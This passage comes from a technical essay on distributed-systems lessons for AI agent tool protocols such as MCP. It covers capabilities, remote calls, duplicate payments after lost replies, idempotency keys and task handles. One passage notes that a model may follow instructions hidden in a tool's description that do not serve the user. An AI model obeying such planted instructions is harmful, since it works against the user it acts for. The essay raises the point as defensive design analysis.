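compile(program, "SYSX/BILL")   # a name, which anyone can type
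compile(program, debugFile)     # a capability, which the customer must already have
```

In the second version, the customer can only pass the compiler a file that they are allowed to write to. Tymshare gives the compiler a separate capability for the statistics file. The compiler uses the customer's capability to write debugging information and Tymshare's to write statistics, so it doesn't need to examine file names or work out whose permission applies. A capability combines designation (saying which file you mean) with authorization (having permission to use it), and GNU's *confused deputy* describes the problem as a possible result of separating them.

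Hardy was the senior architect at Key Logic, which had built a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS. His team had feared that capabilities would take up most of a computer's storage, but he reported that their capability-based systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many other security and naming mechanisms. The paper gives no measurements. Hardy also warned that systems that merely added capabilities to traditional permissions sometimes got the disadvantages of both.

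Capabilities limit what a program can do, but they don't stop it from misusing the access it has. For example, a program with a capability for a bank account can still spend the money badly.

### One security model and two kinds of call

The programming language E uses capabilities for objects on different machines. *Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis, starts from the problem that separately written programs may "destructively interfere" with each other when someone combines them to cooperate. *Concurrency Among Strangers* (Miller, Tribble and Shapiro, 2005) names four difficulties of computing across the internet. Waldo's list included three of them, concurrency, long delays and partial failure. The fourth is that machines "encounter each other's misbehavior".

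Every reference to an object in E is a capability. Code can use an object only if it created the object or received a reference to it. Suppose the assistant wants to let a bill-paying add-on pay the dentist, but doesn't trust the add-on with the whole bank account. Its developer could write this:

```
def makePayer(bank, payee, limit) {
    var left := limit
    return def payer {
        to pay(amount) {
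            require(0 < amount && amount <= left)
            left -= amount
            return bank <- transfer(payee, amount)
        }
    }
}
```

The assistant calls `makePayer` with its bank object, the dentist's name and a limit of 40 euros, and gives the add-on only the resulting `payer`. The add-on can pay this dentist up to 40 euros in total. It can't pay anyone else, because it has no reference to `bank` and no way to get one from `payer`. `payer` also has to protect itself against its callers. For example, if it didn't check for negative amounts, the add-on could pass one to raise its own limit. The add-on is protected from `payer` too, since it gives `payer` nothing except the amount.

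This works the same way when the add-on runs on another machine. Within a program, E prevents code from inventing references. Between machines, it protects them with encrypted connections and long random numbers that outsiders can't guess. A developer can therefore decide who may do what without first deciding where each object will run.

E does distinguish between local and remote objects when it comes to delay and failure. It has two ways to use an object:

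- `payer.pay(40)` is an *immediate call*. The caller waits for the result, as in most languages. This works only if the object is local.
- `payer <- pay(40)` is an *eventual send*. The caller continues at once and receives a *promise*, which resembles a future in Finagle. The promise is later either fulfilled with a result or broken by an error. This works for both local and remote objects.

An add-on on another machine would use the second form:

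```
def receipt := payer <- pay(40)
when (receipt) -> {
    println("The payment was confirmed.")
} catch problem {
    println("No confirmation. The money may or may not have moved.")
}
```

Frantz explains in *Promises in E* that if a programmer mistakenly uses the local form, an immediate call, on a promise that has no result yet, the call causes an error. An early version of the language, described in Electric Communities' *E Programming Language*, extended Java and similarly restricted access to data. Code could not read another object's variables directly, because the object might be on a different machine.

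In Java's RMI, an interface's declaration shows that calls may fail because of the network, but a remote call looks the same as a local one. E uses an arrow (`<-`) to mark every call whose answer may come late or never. Programmers can still use simple immediate calls for objects they know to be local, so E avoids the problem Waldo and colleagues feared, that a single model would make local programming as hard as remote programming.

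The extra work comes when they don't know. *Taxonomy of Messaging Primitives*, part of E's documentation, describes a "puzzling contagion of eventual-ness". An eventual send returns a promise, so the next step has to be an eventual send too, and so on until the program uses `when` to wait for a result. Promises can also save time. In an example from Frantz, a program on one machine asks an object on a second machine for another object there, then sends a message to the promise for that object without waiting for the first answer. If a round trip takes 100 milliseconds, both steps take about 100 milliseconds instead of 200.

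When a promise breaks, the caller can't tell whether the money moved, so E leaves the problem of lost replies unsolved. E was also never widely used, so there is little evidence of how well ordinary programmers would manage with it. Promises did spread, however, and JavaScript now has its own. Frantz wrote the explanation for a mailing list on the design of that language.

### Arguments that bring their own code

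RMI also hid a difference in how local and remote calls pass objects, which affected security. *Java Does not Distribute* (Brose, Löhr and Spiegel, 1997) criticized RMI because a call through the same variable could be either local or remote. In a local Java call, the called code receives a reference to the caller's object and can change the original. In a remote call, RMI sends a copy of the object, unless the object is itself remote.

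To use the copy, the receiver needed the object's class, which contains its code. If the receiver didn't have the class, RMI could download it from an address supplied by the sender. This let programs pass almost any object to another machine, much as in a local call, but it also meant that the receiver could run code chosen by the sender. Later versions of Java ignore the sender's address by default and load classes only from locations set by the receiver's operator.

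Received data could cause harm even if the receiver downloaded no code. Java sends an object by *serializing* it into a sequence of bytes, which the receiver *deserializes* to rebuild the object. The bytes specify which classes to use, and some classes run their own code during rebuilding. A malicious sender could therefore misuse code already installed on the receiver's machine, and the receiving program had no chance to inspect the argument first. Birrell's authentication would not have prevented this if the authenticated party was the attacker.

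The remedy is for the receiver to list the classes it accepts in advance and reject everything else before rebuilding any objects. Developers can also choose a format that describes only plain data. JSON, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) uses for its messages, can represent text, numbers and lists but has no built-in way to specify which class the receiver should load.

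## What do agent tool protocols hide, and from whom?

Java's RMI and the language E showed the difference between local and remote code to the programmer, who decided which calls to make. In an agent, three parties share the programmer's role. A developer builds the host that connects to the servers, a user grants permissions, and a model picks the calls.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives each party a different view, partly because of its history. Jaiswal (2026) explains in *MCP 2026-07-28* that MCP's designers first had one environment in mind, an application such as Claude Desktop communicating with a local process over stdio. This was Waldo and colleagues' middle ground, where one operating system manages both programs. MCP later extended the same kind of tool definition to the network, much as NFS had extended local file operations.

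### What the developer sees

Tool protocols hide the least from the host's developer. The host's configuration gives a command for starting `search_notes` and a web address for `send_payment`, so anyone who reads it can tell the two apart. Once the connections exist, the host calls both tools through the same function, `callTool`.

For a server's developer, one line of code can decide whether a tool is local or remote. With MCP's official TypeScript kit, the developer writes a function, here `buildServer`, that registers the tools, and then chooses one of these lines:

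```typescript
serveStdio(() => buildServer());                 // a local process
export default createMcpHandler(buildServer);    // a web service
```

The tools' own code stays the same. Even a web address doesn't prove that a call crosses a network. *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, a Model Context Protocol migration guide, includes a test in which a client connects to `http://test.local/mcp`, but the server runs inside the same program.

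Servers should attach their name and version to each result as metadata. If a server omits them, the kit treats it as anonymous and the connection still works. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that servers report this identity themselves and that the protocol doesn't verify it. Developers may use it for display and debugging but shouldn't base security decisions on it. An MCP host has to rely on the address or launch command to identify a server, whereas in Birrell's system Grapevine confirmed both parties' names.

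### What the user sees

A user is most likely to learn who operates a remote server when the host first connects to it. In *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens*, Carey describes how the host for a server from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sends the user to Cloudflare to sign in and choose the agent's permissions. A local program such as `search_notes` can start without a sign-in.

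During a task, the user depends on what the host displays. The specification recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use, indicate when it calls one, ask for confirmation, and show the arguments before sending them. Hosts can differ in whether they follow these recommendations, which concern the tool rather than the company behind it. The server supplies the title and icon that the user may see.

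Agents often make tool calls in the user's name. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, describes Anthropic's coding agent as connecting to external services "under your identity". A payment company may therefore see a request as coming from its customer when a model wrote it.

Showing a user the arguments of a tool call doesn't fully reveal where they go. A server can mark an argument so that the client copies it into the headers of the web request, where network equipment along the way can read it. The Model Context Protocol's tools page advises server developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) presents a draft extension that gives the user a clearer role in file transfers. Under this extension, the host asks the user before it sends a file, or applies a preset policy if no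 user is present. The host also fills in the file argument itself, and the file reaches its destination without entering the model's context.

### What the model sees

Duplicate names in a merged tool list can cause data to go to the wrong party. If the notes program and a web search company both offered a `search` tool, a mix-up could send a query about the user's private notes to the search company. The host should distinguish such tools with prefixes it assigns itself, not the names that servers report for themselves, because two servers may report the same name. On DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, one developer describes renaming two such tools `brave_search` and `fs_search` in a list of 87.

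Such a prefix may be the only trace of the server in what the model reads. It helps the host deliver calls, but `fs_` suggests only that a tool works with files, not who wrote it. The server reports its name and version in metadata, which the host need not pass on to the model. The server's author can still advise the model on how to use the server through an optional `instructions` field, but the protocol doesn't give the model a verified statement of who that author is.

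The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol did make one hidden thing visible to the model, a handle for the state a server keeps between calls. A server that has to keep a shopping cart, for example, now returns a handle such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, and the model includes it in later calls. The protocol's maintainers found that this worked better than hiding the state in the connection, because the model can see the handle and use it with several tools, but they published no measurements. If the server authenticates its callers, the handle is "a name, not a capability", so the server must check the caller's permission each time the handle is used.

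The table below assumes a host that follows the recommendations and adds no information of its own.

| | Host's developer | User | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator** | Launch command or web address, plus an unverified name that the server may omit | Sign-in page when connecting to a remote service, then whatever the host displays | At most a prefix and the server's own wording |
| **Location** | Usually clear from the configuration | Depends on the host | No field for it |
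| **Permissions** | The credentials that the host holds for each server | The permissions granted at sign-in | Only which tools appear and which calls fail |
| **Data destination** | The server that receives the call | The arguments, if the host shows them | The arguments, but not who receives them |

None of the three can see what a server does with the data it receives. `send_payment` might pass the payee's name to a fraud-checking company, and nothing in the protocol would show that.

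### How a model differs from a program

In a conventional program, a programmer chooses the remote service, reads its documentation and decides how to handle errors before the program runs. Varda and Pai (2025), in *Code Mode: the better way to use MCP*, point out that an agent can use a server that the agent's developers have never heard of. The model therefore makes many of the programmer's choices during the task, using only the information in its context.

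A compiler ignores the comments in an interface definition, but a model reads a tool's description and may follow instructions in it, including ones that don't serve the user. A model also copies data less dependably than a program does, and Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) warns that models may make more mistakes when they copy large documents or complex data from one call to the next. But a model can make sense of a result that no programmer anticipated.

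Finally, a model processes everything it reads as *tokens*, which are short pieces of text. In Anthropic's example, an agent attaches the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting to a customer record. The transcript passes through the model twice, first as the result of one tool call and then as an argument to another, which could add 50,000 tokens.

### Servers presented as code libraries

This cost led Cloudflare in September 2025 and Anthropic in November 2025 to propose that models write code instead of calling tools one at a time. Varda and Pai add that models have seen a great deal of real code in training but only a small set of contrived tool calls. The protocol's own guidance for client developers now describes the method:

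1. The host reads the tool definitions and generates a function for each tool.
2. The model writes a script that calls these functions.
3. The script runs in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with no direct network access. When the script calls a function, the host intercepts the call, adds any credentials and sends an ordinary `tools/call` message to the right server.
4. The server's result goes back to the script. The model sees only what the script prints or returns.

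For the dentist's bill, the model might write this:

```typescript
import { searchNotes } from "./servers/notes";
import { sendPayment } from "./servers/payments";

const note = await searchNotes({ query: "dentist" });
const amount = note.text.match(/\d+\.\d\d/)[0];   // first sum in the note
const receipt = await sendPayment({ payee: "Harbour Dental", amount });
console.log(receipt);
```

The generated functions closely resemble Birrell and Nelson's stubs, with tool definitions in place of Lupine's interface modules. In *MCP is not REST API*, Lee (2025) similarly compares MCP with gRPC, whose stubs also make network calls look like local ones.

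However, in Lupine the type of every result was known, while MCP servers don't have to describe their output. In Varda and Pai's example, all four generated functions return an object with unknown contents. The functions also return promises, so the script must use `await`, which marks a possible delay, as E's arrow does. But the script awaits a tool on the same laptop in the same way. A function in the sandbox can reach a server only through the host, which can refuse the call.

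The code can hide who operates a server as thoroughly as a flat list does. Varda and Pai connect to a server at `gitmcp.io` that provides documentation for a Cloudflare project. The generated code mentions GitHub and Cloudflare in its comments but never `gitmcp.io`, so a model that reads it could easily attribute the server to the wrong company. Anthropic's version puts each server's functions in a separate folder, so the model can at least see which tools belong together. But a folder called `google-drive` names the service its tools work with, and someone other than Google may have written the server.

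The script in the example above also hides the note from the model. If the note lists an old bill before the new one, the script pays the old amount, a mistake that a model reading the note might have caught. The client guidance requires the host to check each call that a script makes, even if the user has approved the script. It also tells developers to treat results from one server as untrusted input to another.

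### How many tokens does this save?

Anthropic's example reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000 by loading only the tool definitions that a task needs. The client guidance gives the same two figures for tool search, which also loads definitions on demand but doesn't require the model to write code. The figures are therefore weak evidence that writing code itself saves tokens.

Comparisons on whole tasks found smaller savings. Red Hat's *Code execution with MCP* (2026) reports 53% less token overhead on identical tasks. In a test by the research firm AIMultiple, input fell by 78.5%, from 770,852 to 165,496 tokens. The model had to write the scripts, so output more than doubled, from 4,345 to 9,585 tokens, but the total still fell by 77.4%.

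The method has since spread. Anthropic offers it on its developer platform as "programmatic tool calling". Developers using the open-source library mcp-use can turn it on with a single argument, `code_mode=True`. The library's documentation says to use this mode only with trusted code in a trusted environment, and to put the whole client in a sandbox if untrusted text could influence the code.

Cloudflare also moved the technique into the server, so that a host doesn't need its own sandbox. Carey describes a server that covers more than 2,500 operations with two tools, `search` and `execute`. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for one tool per operation. But a call to `execute` has the same tool name whether it reads a setting or deletes one. Gateways can authorize calls by the tool name in the request headers, but that name shows little about what a call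 to this server will do. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* therefore tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals where the operations take place.

### Remote agents instead of remote functions

Agent2Agent, a separate protocol, presents the remote party as an agent that takes on a task. Someone who calls a function expects a value, while someone who gives a contractor a job expects to wait, answer questions and perhaps get an incomplete result. Describing `send_payment` as a task for the payment company would show that another party does the work.

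MCP has moved partly in this direction. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes an optional Tasks extension that lets a server answer a long-running request with a durable handle, which the client can use to check progress and collect the result later. This makes the delay visible, but the interface still presents the other party to the model as a tool rather than an organization, and neither description guarantees that the other party is honest.

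### Did MCP ignore the lessons of remote procedure calls?

Julien Simon, in *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices Will Burn Enterprises*, argues that the June 2025 MCP specification left out features that earlier systems had shown to be necessary. The table compares Simon's main criticisms with the July 2026 revision, as described in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*.

| Simon's charge | What the revision changed | Answered? |
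|---|---|---|
| Sessions make it hard to spread requests over several machines | Removed sessions | Yes |
| Nobody can trace a request across services | Documented how to pass along identifiers from OpenTelemetry, a tracing standard | Yes, where developers use them |
| Clients can't cache answers | Added cache lifetimes for lists and resources, but not for tool results | Partly |
| Type checking is weak | Allowed more detailed schemas, but output schemas remain optional | Partly |
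| Authentication came late and covers only web connections | Tightened the rules for web connections | Partly |
| Clients can't find servers automatically | Added a way to query a server that the client can already reach | Barely |
| Error codes don't separate temporary from permanent failures | Reserved a range of codes for the protocol | Barely |
| Calls have no standard rules for safe retries | Required clients to send a new request after a broken response stream | No |
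| A call can't stream data in both directions | Replaced requests from servers with repeated requests from clients | No |
| Languages lack a shared generator for client code | Nothing listed | No |
| Calls don't pass on deadlines | Nothing listed | No |
| Tools have no version numbers | Nothing listed | No |
| Nobody can attribute costs to departments or tools | Nothing listed | No |

Simon was right about sessions, and the maintainers removed them. Some of Simon's other criticisms were wrong or overstated. Simon writes that stdio starts a new process for every interaction, but the official TypeScript SDK starts the server once and keeps it running. Developers can match responses to requests because every request has an `id`. Simon also calls MCP's messages "schemaless JSON" but later refers to the protocol's "basic JSON schemas".

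Changes to the specification take time to reach running software. The new TypeScript kit still uses the 2025 protocol unless a developer opts in to the newer one. *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next revision.

Most of Simon's list concerns reliability and operating costs. Deadlines and tool versions would help developers a great deal, but the model would still have no information about who runs `send_payment`.

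### Replies to the criticism

Varda and Pai's main argument for MCP is that connection, authorization and documentation work the same way for every server, so developers don't have to write a new integration for each service. This is a good reason to have a common protocol, but it doesn't justify leaving the operator out of what the model reads, because a uniform protocol could include the operator in every tool definition.

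Easy integration also has a drawback. Lee complains that many developers simply wrap an existing web interface in MCP. Transferring a blog post to a new owner might then take three calls, to check the current owner, change the record and log the change, and a failure between them leaves the job half done. Lee recommends a single tool that performs all the steps on the server. Some developers don't need the uniformity. Willison (2025) writes in *Code execution with MCP* that he no longer uses MCP with coding agents and prefers command-line programs. Carey replies that command-line programs need a shell, which some environments lack and which exposes more to attackers than a sandbox does.

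Another defense is that a model can read an error and adapt, so MCP doesn't need the elaborate error codes of older systems. Under the specification, if a server rejects a date with the message that it "must be in the future", the host should show the message to the model so that it can correct the date and try again. A conventional program could do this only if its programmer had expected the error. But this defense works only when an informative error arrives. If the response is lost, the model has nothing to read, and a server that misreads an amount may report success. Simon expects that a model given a date in the wrong format might invent one instead of failing cleanly, though neither side offers measurements.

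Code execution also loses part of this advantage, because the script receives the error first and the model wrote the script before the error occurred. If the script stops partway, the client guidance makes the model responsible for reporting any changes the script has already made.

A defender could also say that MCP already treats every tool as remote. Each request carries everything the server needs, even over stdio, and by default a host should assume that an unlabeled tool may do damage. This resembles the safer of the two designs that Waldo and colleagues considered, in which every interface allows for interruptions. They expected programmers to refuse the extra work, but MCP's designers and the developers of its SDKs have done much of it, so the objection is weaker for MCP.

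But a cautious host can't make up for what a tool's interface lacks. Waldo and colleagues wanted each remote operation to define what happens after an interruption, while MCP leaves this to the tool's author. Even if the host asks the user to confirm every payment, `send_payment` still accepts only a payee and an amount, with no field to show that a second request is for the same bill.

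## What happens when a remote tool is slow or its reply is lost?

Suppose the assistant asks `send_payment` to pay Harbour Dental 40 euros. The payment company moves the money, but the user's internet connection drops before the reply reaches the laptop. The assistant and the payment company can both follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification of 28 July 2026 exactly, and the user can still pay twice:

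1. The client sends the payment as request 7 and waits for the response stream to deliver a reply.
2. The payment company transfers 40 euros.
3. The connection breaks, so the reply never arrives.
4. The server detects the closed stream and must treat it as a cancellation. It has already made the payment, so it may ignore the cancellation, but it must not send anything more about request 7.
5. The client can't reopen the old stream, so it sends the same payment again as request 8.
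6. The server has no reason to connect the two requests. It transfers another 40 euros and replies "Paid 40.00 euros to Harbour Dental".

The assistant tells its user that it paid 40 euros, when 80 have left the account. The reply it received contains no error.

The fifth step depends on how the client's developers read one sentence. According to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes, a broken stream loses the request, and clients "MUST re-issue it" under a new ID. Taken literally, this requires a retry even for a payment. A more cautious reading is that a client may choose whether to retry, but must use a new ID if it does. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) fits the cautious reading better. It tells a client whose request has timed out to cancel the request and stop waiting, and doesn't mention a retry. Under that reading, a host could ask the user to check their account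 before it retries.

A slow server can cause the same problem as a broken connection. Clients should set a time limit for every request. They may restart the timer when the server reports progress, but should still enforce a maximum total wait. When time runs out, the client closes the stream. If the payment goes through a second later, the server may no longer send the confirmation, and the client should ignore any reply that arrives anyway. A shorter limit therefore makes the assistant more responsive but leaves the outcome of more payments unknown.

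Birrell and Nelson set no time limit on calls, and callers probed the server's machine while waiting for a reply. MCP had a similar probe, `ping`, until the July 2026 revision removed it. Hefner and Roth (2025) argue in *Make MCP Stateless* that any ordinary call already proves that a server is running. But neither a probe nor another call shows whether the server is still working on request 7.

### Earlier rules let clients reconnect

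Model Context Protocol's *Transports* contains the rules of the November 2025 revision, which treated a lost connection very differently:

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a lost connection | The server should not read it as a cancellation | The server must treat it as a cancellation |
| How a client cancels over the web | It sends a cancellation message | It closes the response stream |
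| How a client gets a missed reply | It reconnects and names the last event it received, if the server supports this | It can't, and has to send a new request |

Under the older rules, the payment company could finish its work during the outage. The assistant could then reconnect and read the original confirmation without making a second payment. But servers didn't have to support this, and without it the client faced the same uncertainty as today.

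Hefner and Roth wanted any of a company's machines to answer any request. Resumable streams were an obstacle because they required a server to keep a record of each request after the connection failed. Their proposal instead uses the Tasks feature for work that must survive a dropped connection.

The new rule makes sense for a long search, since the server can stop working on an answer that nobody will receive. It helps with a payment only if the server detects the break before it transfers the money. If the break comes during the transfer, the outcome depends on how the developers wrote the server.

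Hefner and Roth also write that the transport should be "an implementation detail only", which is a clear statement of location transparency. Yet their cancellation rule treats a network failure as cancelling the call, which can't happen over stdio, where the client has to send an explicit message to cancel.

### Why a request ID can't identify a repeat

The payment company might receive these three requests:

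```
id 7   send_payment   Harbour Dental   40.00
id 8   send_payment   Harbour Dental   40.00
id 9   send_payment   Harbour Dental   40.00
```

Request 8 is a retry of request 7, while request 9 pays for a second appointment. The messages contain nothing that distinguishes the retry from the new purchase, and the queue that Waldo and colleagues described had the same problem with retries and new jobs.

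Reusing the number 7 for the retry wouldn't solve the problem. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, explains that the ID exists only to let the sender match a reply to its request. It has to differ from the IDs of the sender's other unanswered requests, but not from those of requests that have already been answered. The official TypeScript and Python kits count upwards separately for each client, so many of the payment company's customers will send a request 7, and the same customer may send another after restarting the assistant.

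The server could compare the arguments instead, but it might then reject request 9, which is a real bill. It might also miss a retry, because a model may write the arguments differently the second time. For example, the server would treat a payment to "Harbour Dental Practice" as a new request. Munjal warns of this in the conference talk *Why MCP actions aren’t as safe as you think*.

### Idempotency keys

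An *idempotency key* is an identifier that the caller creates for one intended action and sends with every attempt at it. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (2025), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, describes how a web service should handle these keys. The service processes the first request with a key normally. If the same request arrives again after the first has finished, the service returns the earlier result, whether that was a success or an error. It may also store a *fingerprint* of the request to check that the two match. The service must publish its rules, including how long it keeps keys if they expire.

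The payment company could implement this as follows:

```
send_payment(payee, amount, key):
    begin transaction
        if this customer has used this key before:
            if payee or amount differ: return an error
            return the stored result
        transfer(payee, amount)
        store the key, the arguments and the result
    commit transaction
```

The transaction makes the transfer and the stored key take effect together. Without it, the server could crash after moving the money but before storing the key, and the next attempt would pay again. The server also has to handle a retry that arrives while the first attempt is still running, for example by making the retry wait. If the transfer happens at a separate bank, the payment company's database can't include it in the transaction. The company then has to send the bank a key too, and the bank has to check that key.

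MCP has no standard field for such a key. In March 2026, *wip* (MarlzRana, 2026) proposed adding an `idempotencyKey` to tool calls so that clients could safely retry after a timeout, but the proposal closed without becoming part of the protocol. Tool authors can still add a key as an ordinary argument. Amazon Web Services tells developers who relied on resumable streams to make their tools idempotent, because clients will resend broken calls. This moves the work of handling lost replies from the protocol to the author of every tool that changes something.

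If the client itself resends a call, it can easily reuse the key. But if the client gives up and the host tells the model that the call timed out, the model may write a new call to `send_payment`. If the host creates a new key for each call the model writes, the server will treat this as a new payment. The host could ask the model to supply the key, but the model might make up a different one on its second try. An invoice number is safer because it identifies the bill rather than the attempt. The dentist's bill might have one, but many actions have no such number.

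In Munjal's demonstration, the response to a refund request gets lost, the agent retries, and the customer receives two refunds. With an idempotency key, the same retry produces only one. The demonstration shows how the failure happens and that the fix works, but it doesn't measure how often agents cause the failure in practice.

### How often would a payment run twice?

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Suppose the client loses the reply with probability *q* after each execution, and retries until it receives one. The server then executes the call exactly *k* times if the first *k* − 1 replies get lost and the next one arrives. The probability of this is q^(k−1) × (1 − q), which gives an average of

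```
1 × (1−q) + 2 × q(1−q) + 3 × q²(1−q) + ... = 1 / (1−q)
```

executions per call. For a task with *n* different calls, the chance that at least one of them runs more than once is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The loss rates below are assumptions, not measurements:

| Chance of losing a reply | Average executions per call | Chance of a repeat in 50 calls | Average extra executions in 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
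| 0.1% | 1.001 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1% | 1.010 | 39% | 0.51 |
| 5% | 1.053 | 92% | 2.63 |

At 1%, a single call is rarely repeated, but a task with 50 calls has a 39% chance of repeating at least one. Most of these repeats may be harmless, since reading a calendar twice changes nothing. Requests that fail on their way to the server don't count towards *q*, because the server never executed them, but the client can't distinguish them from requests whose replies were lost.

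Limiting retries barely reduces duplicate executions. At a 1% loss rate, allowing at most one retry lowers the average from 1.0101 executions to 1.0100, because the first retry causes most of the duplicates.

The calculation assumes that losses are independent, but real failures tend to cluster, which concentrates repeats in fewer tasks. Suppose that 2% of tasks run during an outage in which half of all replies are lost, and that no replies are lost at other times. On average, 1% of first replies are still lost, but only about 2% of 50-call tasks contain a repeat, instead of 39%. Each of those tasks performs about 50 extra executions.

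Several layers of software may also retry the same call without coordinating. Munjal counts five and recommends that only one of them handle retries. If all five are nested and each makes up to three attempts, one payment could reach the server up to 3⁵ = 243 times.

### When the server has a question

Some calls stop partway because the server needs more information, such as the user's approval of a new payee. Before July 2026, the server could request it over the open stream. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server instead ends the call, and the client repeats the call with the answer and a new request ID.

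Resuming a call is a retry, as TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* points out. The article also cites the US National Security Agency's warning that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. This planned retry is safe as long as the server hasn't moved any money yet. The server also can't assume the client will come back, so it should ask its questions before it does anything it can't undo.

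The server can attach a string called `requestState` to its questions, and the client must return it unchanged. The string carries whatever the server needs to continue, so a different machine can process the second request without looking anything up. Since the string passes through the client, the server must assume an attacker may have altered it. If the string affects permissions or business logic, the server must protect it, for instance with a cryptographic signature. The specification also recommends including the user's identity, a short expiry time and a digest of the original request in the string.

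These checks prevent someone from using the string for another customer or another payment, but they don't prevent someone from using it twice before it expires. A server that needs to accept each string only once must keep its own record of the strings it has accepted. A payment service therefore can't be completely stateless, because some machine has to store a record that the payment took place.

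With such a record, `requestState` could also serve as a server-created idempotency key. The payment company would put a payment number in the string. If the final reply were lost and the client sent the same string again, the server would recognize the number and return the earlier result. But if the model started over with a new call, the server would issue a new number and could pay twice.

Client software can hide these extra requests from the host's developer. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby client gets the answers from functions the developer has registered, then automatically resends the call. The developer writes one call to `call_tool`, however many requests the client sends. As with Birrell and Nelson's stubs, this is convenient, but the source code doesn't show where a reply could get lost.

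### Tasks for long jobs

If the payment company uses the Tasks extension, its first reply to a `send_payment` call is a handle for the job:

```json
{
  "resultType": "task",
  "taskId": "786512e2-9e0d-44bd-8f29-789f320fe840",
  "status": "working",
  "createdAt": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
  "lastUpdatedAt": "2026-12-05T10:30:00Z",
  "ttlMs": 3600000,
  "pollIntervalMs": 5000
}
```

The client asks for the task's status about every five seconds with a `tasks/get` request. *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) makes this request read-only, so the client can safely repeat it if a reply is lost. The client should also save the task ID to disk so that it can continue after a crash.

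In *Tasks*, an earlier proposal for the feature, Bansal and Chang (2025) explained why the host's software, rather than the model, should check on jobs. They drew on cases from Amazon and its customers, some of whom had split long jobs into one tool that started the work and another that fetched the result. In one case, the model made up job names if it hadn't listed the real ones first. In another, it checked the job once, said it was waiting and ended its turn, so nothing happened until the user wrote again. These are individual reports, with no figures on how often such errors occurred.

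Tasks greatly shorten the time during which a lost connection can cause a duplicate. If a connection breaks at random once every ten hours on average, a 30-minute call over an open stream has about a 5% chance of losing its reply. If the server instead returns a handle within 0.2 seconds, the chance of losing the handle is about 1 in 180,000.

The reply that contains the handle can still get lost. The server must create the task before it replies, so the task would exist but the client wouldn't have its ID. The client can't ask for a list of its tasks either. Chang and McCaffrey removed that function because some servers can't reliably tell which tasks belong to which caller, and a list might reveal other people's tasks. If the client calls `send_payment` again, it may start a second task.

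Bansal and Chang proposed in 2025 that the client create the task ID. After a lost reply, the client would send the same ID again, and the server would return an error because the ID already existed, which would confirm that the first attempt had worked. However, they wrote only that the server "MAY" check for duplicates, and servers without support for Tasks would have ignored the ID and run the job again. In the released version, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* (2025), the receiver of the request creates the ID instead. The 2026 extension keeps that choice and also lets the server alone decide whether to create a task, so the assistant can't insist on one for payments.

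Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* sets out three further limits that a host's developers need to take into account:

- A task with the status `completed` may have failed. The status means that the tool returned a result, and that result can be an error such as "insufficient funds".
- A server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work. The payment may still go through.
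- A server may delete a task after it expires. The message "Task not found" then doesn't show whether the payment took place.

### Handles and pointers

A server can also avoid duplicates by splitting a payment into two tools. The first, `create_payment`, records the payee and the amount and returns a handle such as `pay_x7k2`. The second, `confirm_payment`, takes the handle and moves the money. If the first reply is lost, the server has an unused draft, which it can delete later. If the second reply is lost, the model can confirm the same handle again, and the server can detect that it has already paid.

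The handle appears in the conversation, unlike a key held only by the host, so it also protects against retries by the model, provided the model reuses it. If the model responds to a timeout by calling `create_payment` again, it gets a new handle, and confirming that one would pay the bill twice.

Alexander's proposal made such handles the standard way to keep state between calls, because the sessions they replaced had no predictable lifetime. ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, so a shopping cart stored in the session disappeared before the next call. Most desktop applications kept one session for as long as they were running, so several conversations could share a cart. Handles make sharing an explicit choice. Two agents can share one cart and still use separate browsers, because each object has its own handle. The handle is also still in the text when a user reopens a saved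 conversation.

A handle resembles the pointers that Waldo and colleagues warned about. Both are useless away from where the data is stored, so a notes server can't do anything with `pay_x7k2`. But a program that follows a wrong pointer may read or overwrite unrelated data without warning, while a server looks up each handle and can reject one it doesn't recognize. Alexander recommends a clear error, such as a message that the basket has expired, so that the model can create a new basket.

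A model can also lose a handle, because many hosts summarize long conversations to save space. If the summary leaves out `pay_x7k2`, the draft remains on the server but the model can no longer refer to it. Alexander answers that models already copy file paths and web addresses reliably, and that a summary that drops recent results would cause problems with sessions too. The proposal suggests that servers offer a tool that lists what the model has created.

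If a server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who obtains a handle can use it, much like one of Hardy's capabilities, even though the specification calls a handle "a name, not a capability". Alexander advises such servers to build handles from at least 128 random bits and to limit how long the handles remain valid.

### How much does distance slow an agent down?

In an agent, the model's response time often hides the speed gap between remote and local calls that concerned Waldo and colleagues. Suppose the assistant has to look up 20 invoices, and each model response takes 2 seconds, each remote call 0.2 seconds and each local call 0.001 seconds. The last model response in each case is the answer to the user.

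| How the assistant makes the 20 calls | Model responses | Total with remote tool | Total with local tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per model response | 21 | 46.0 s | 42.0 s |
| A script that makes one call after another | 2 | 8.0 s | 4.0 s |
| All calls at once, or one call for all 20 invoices | 2 | 4.2 s | 4.0 s |

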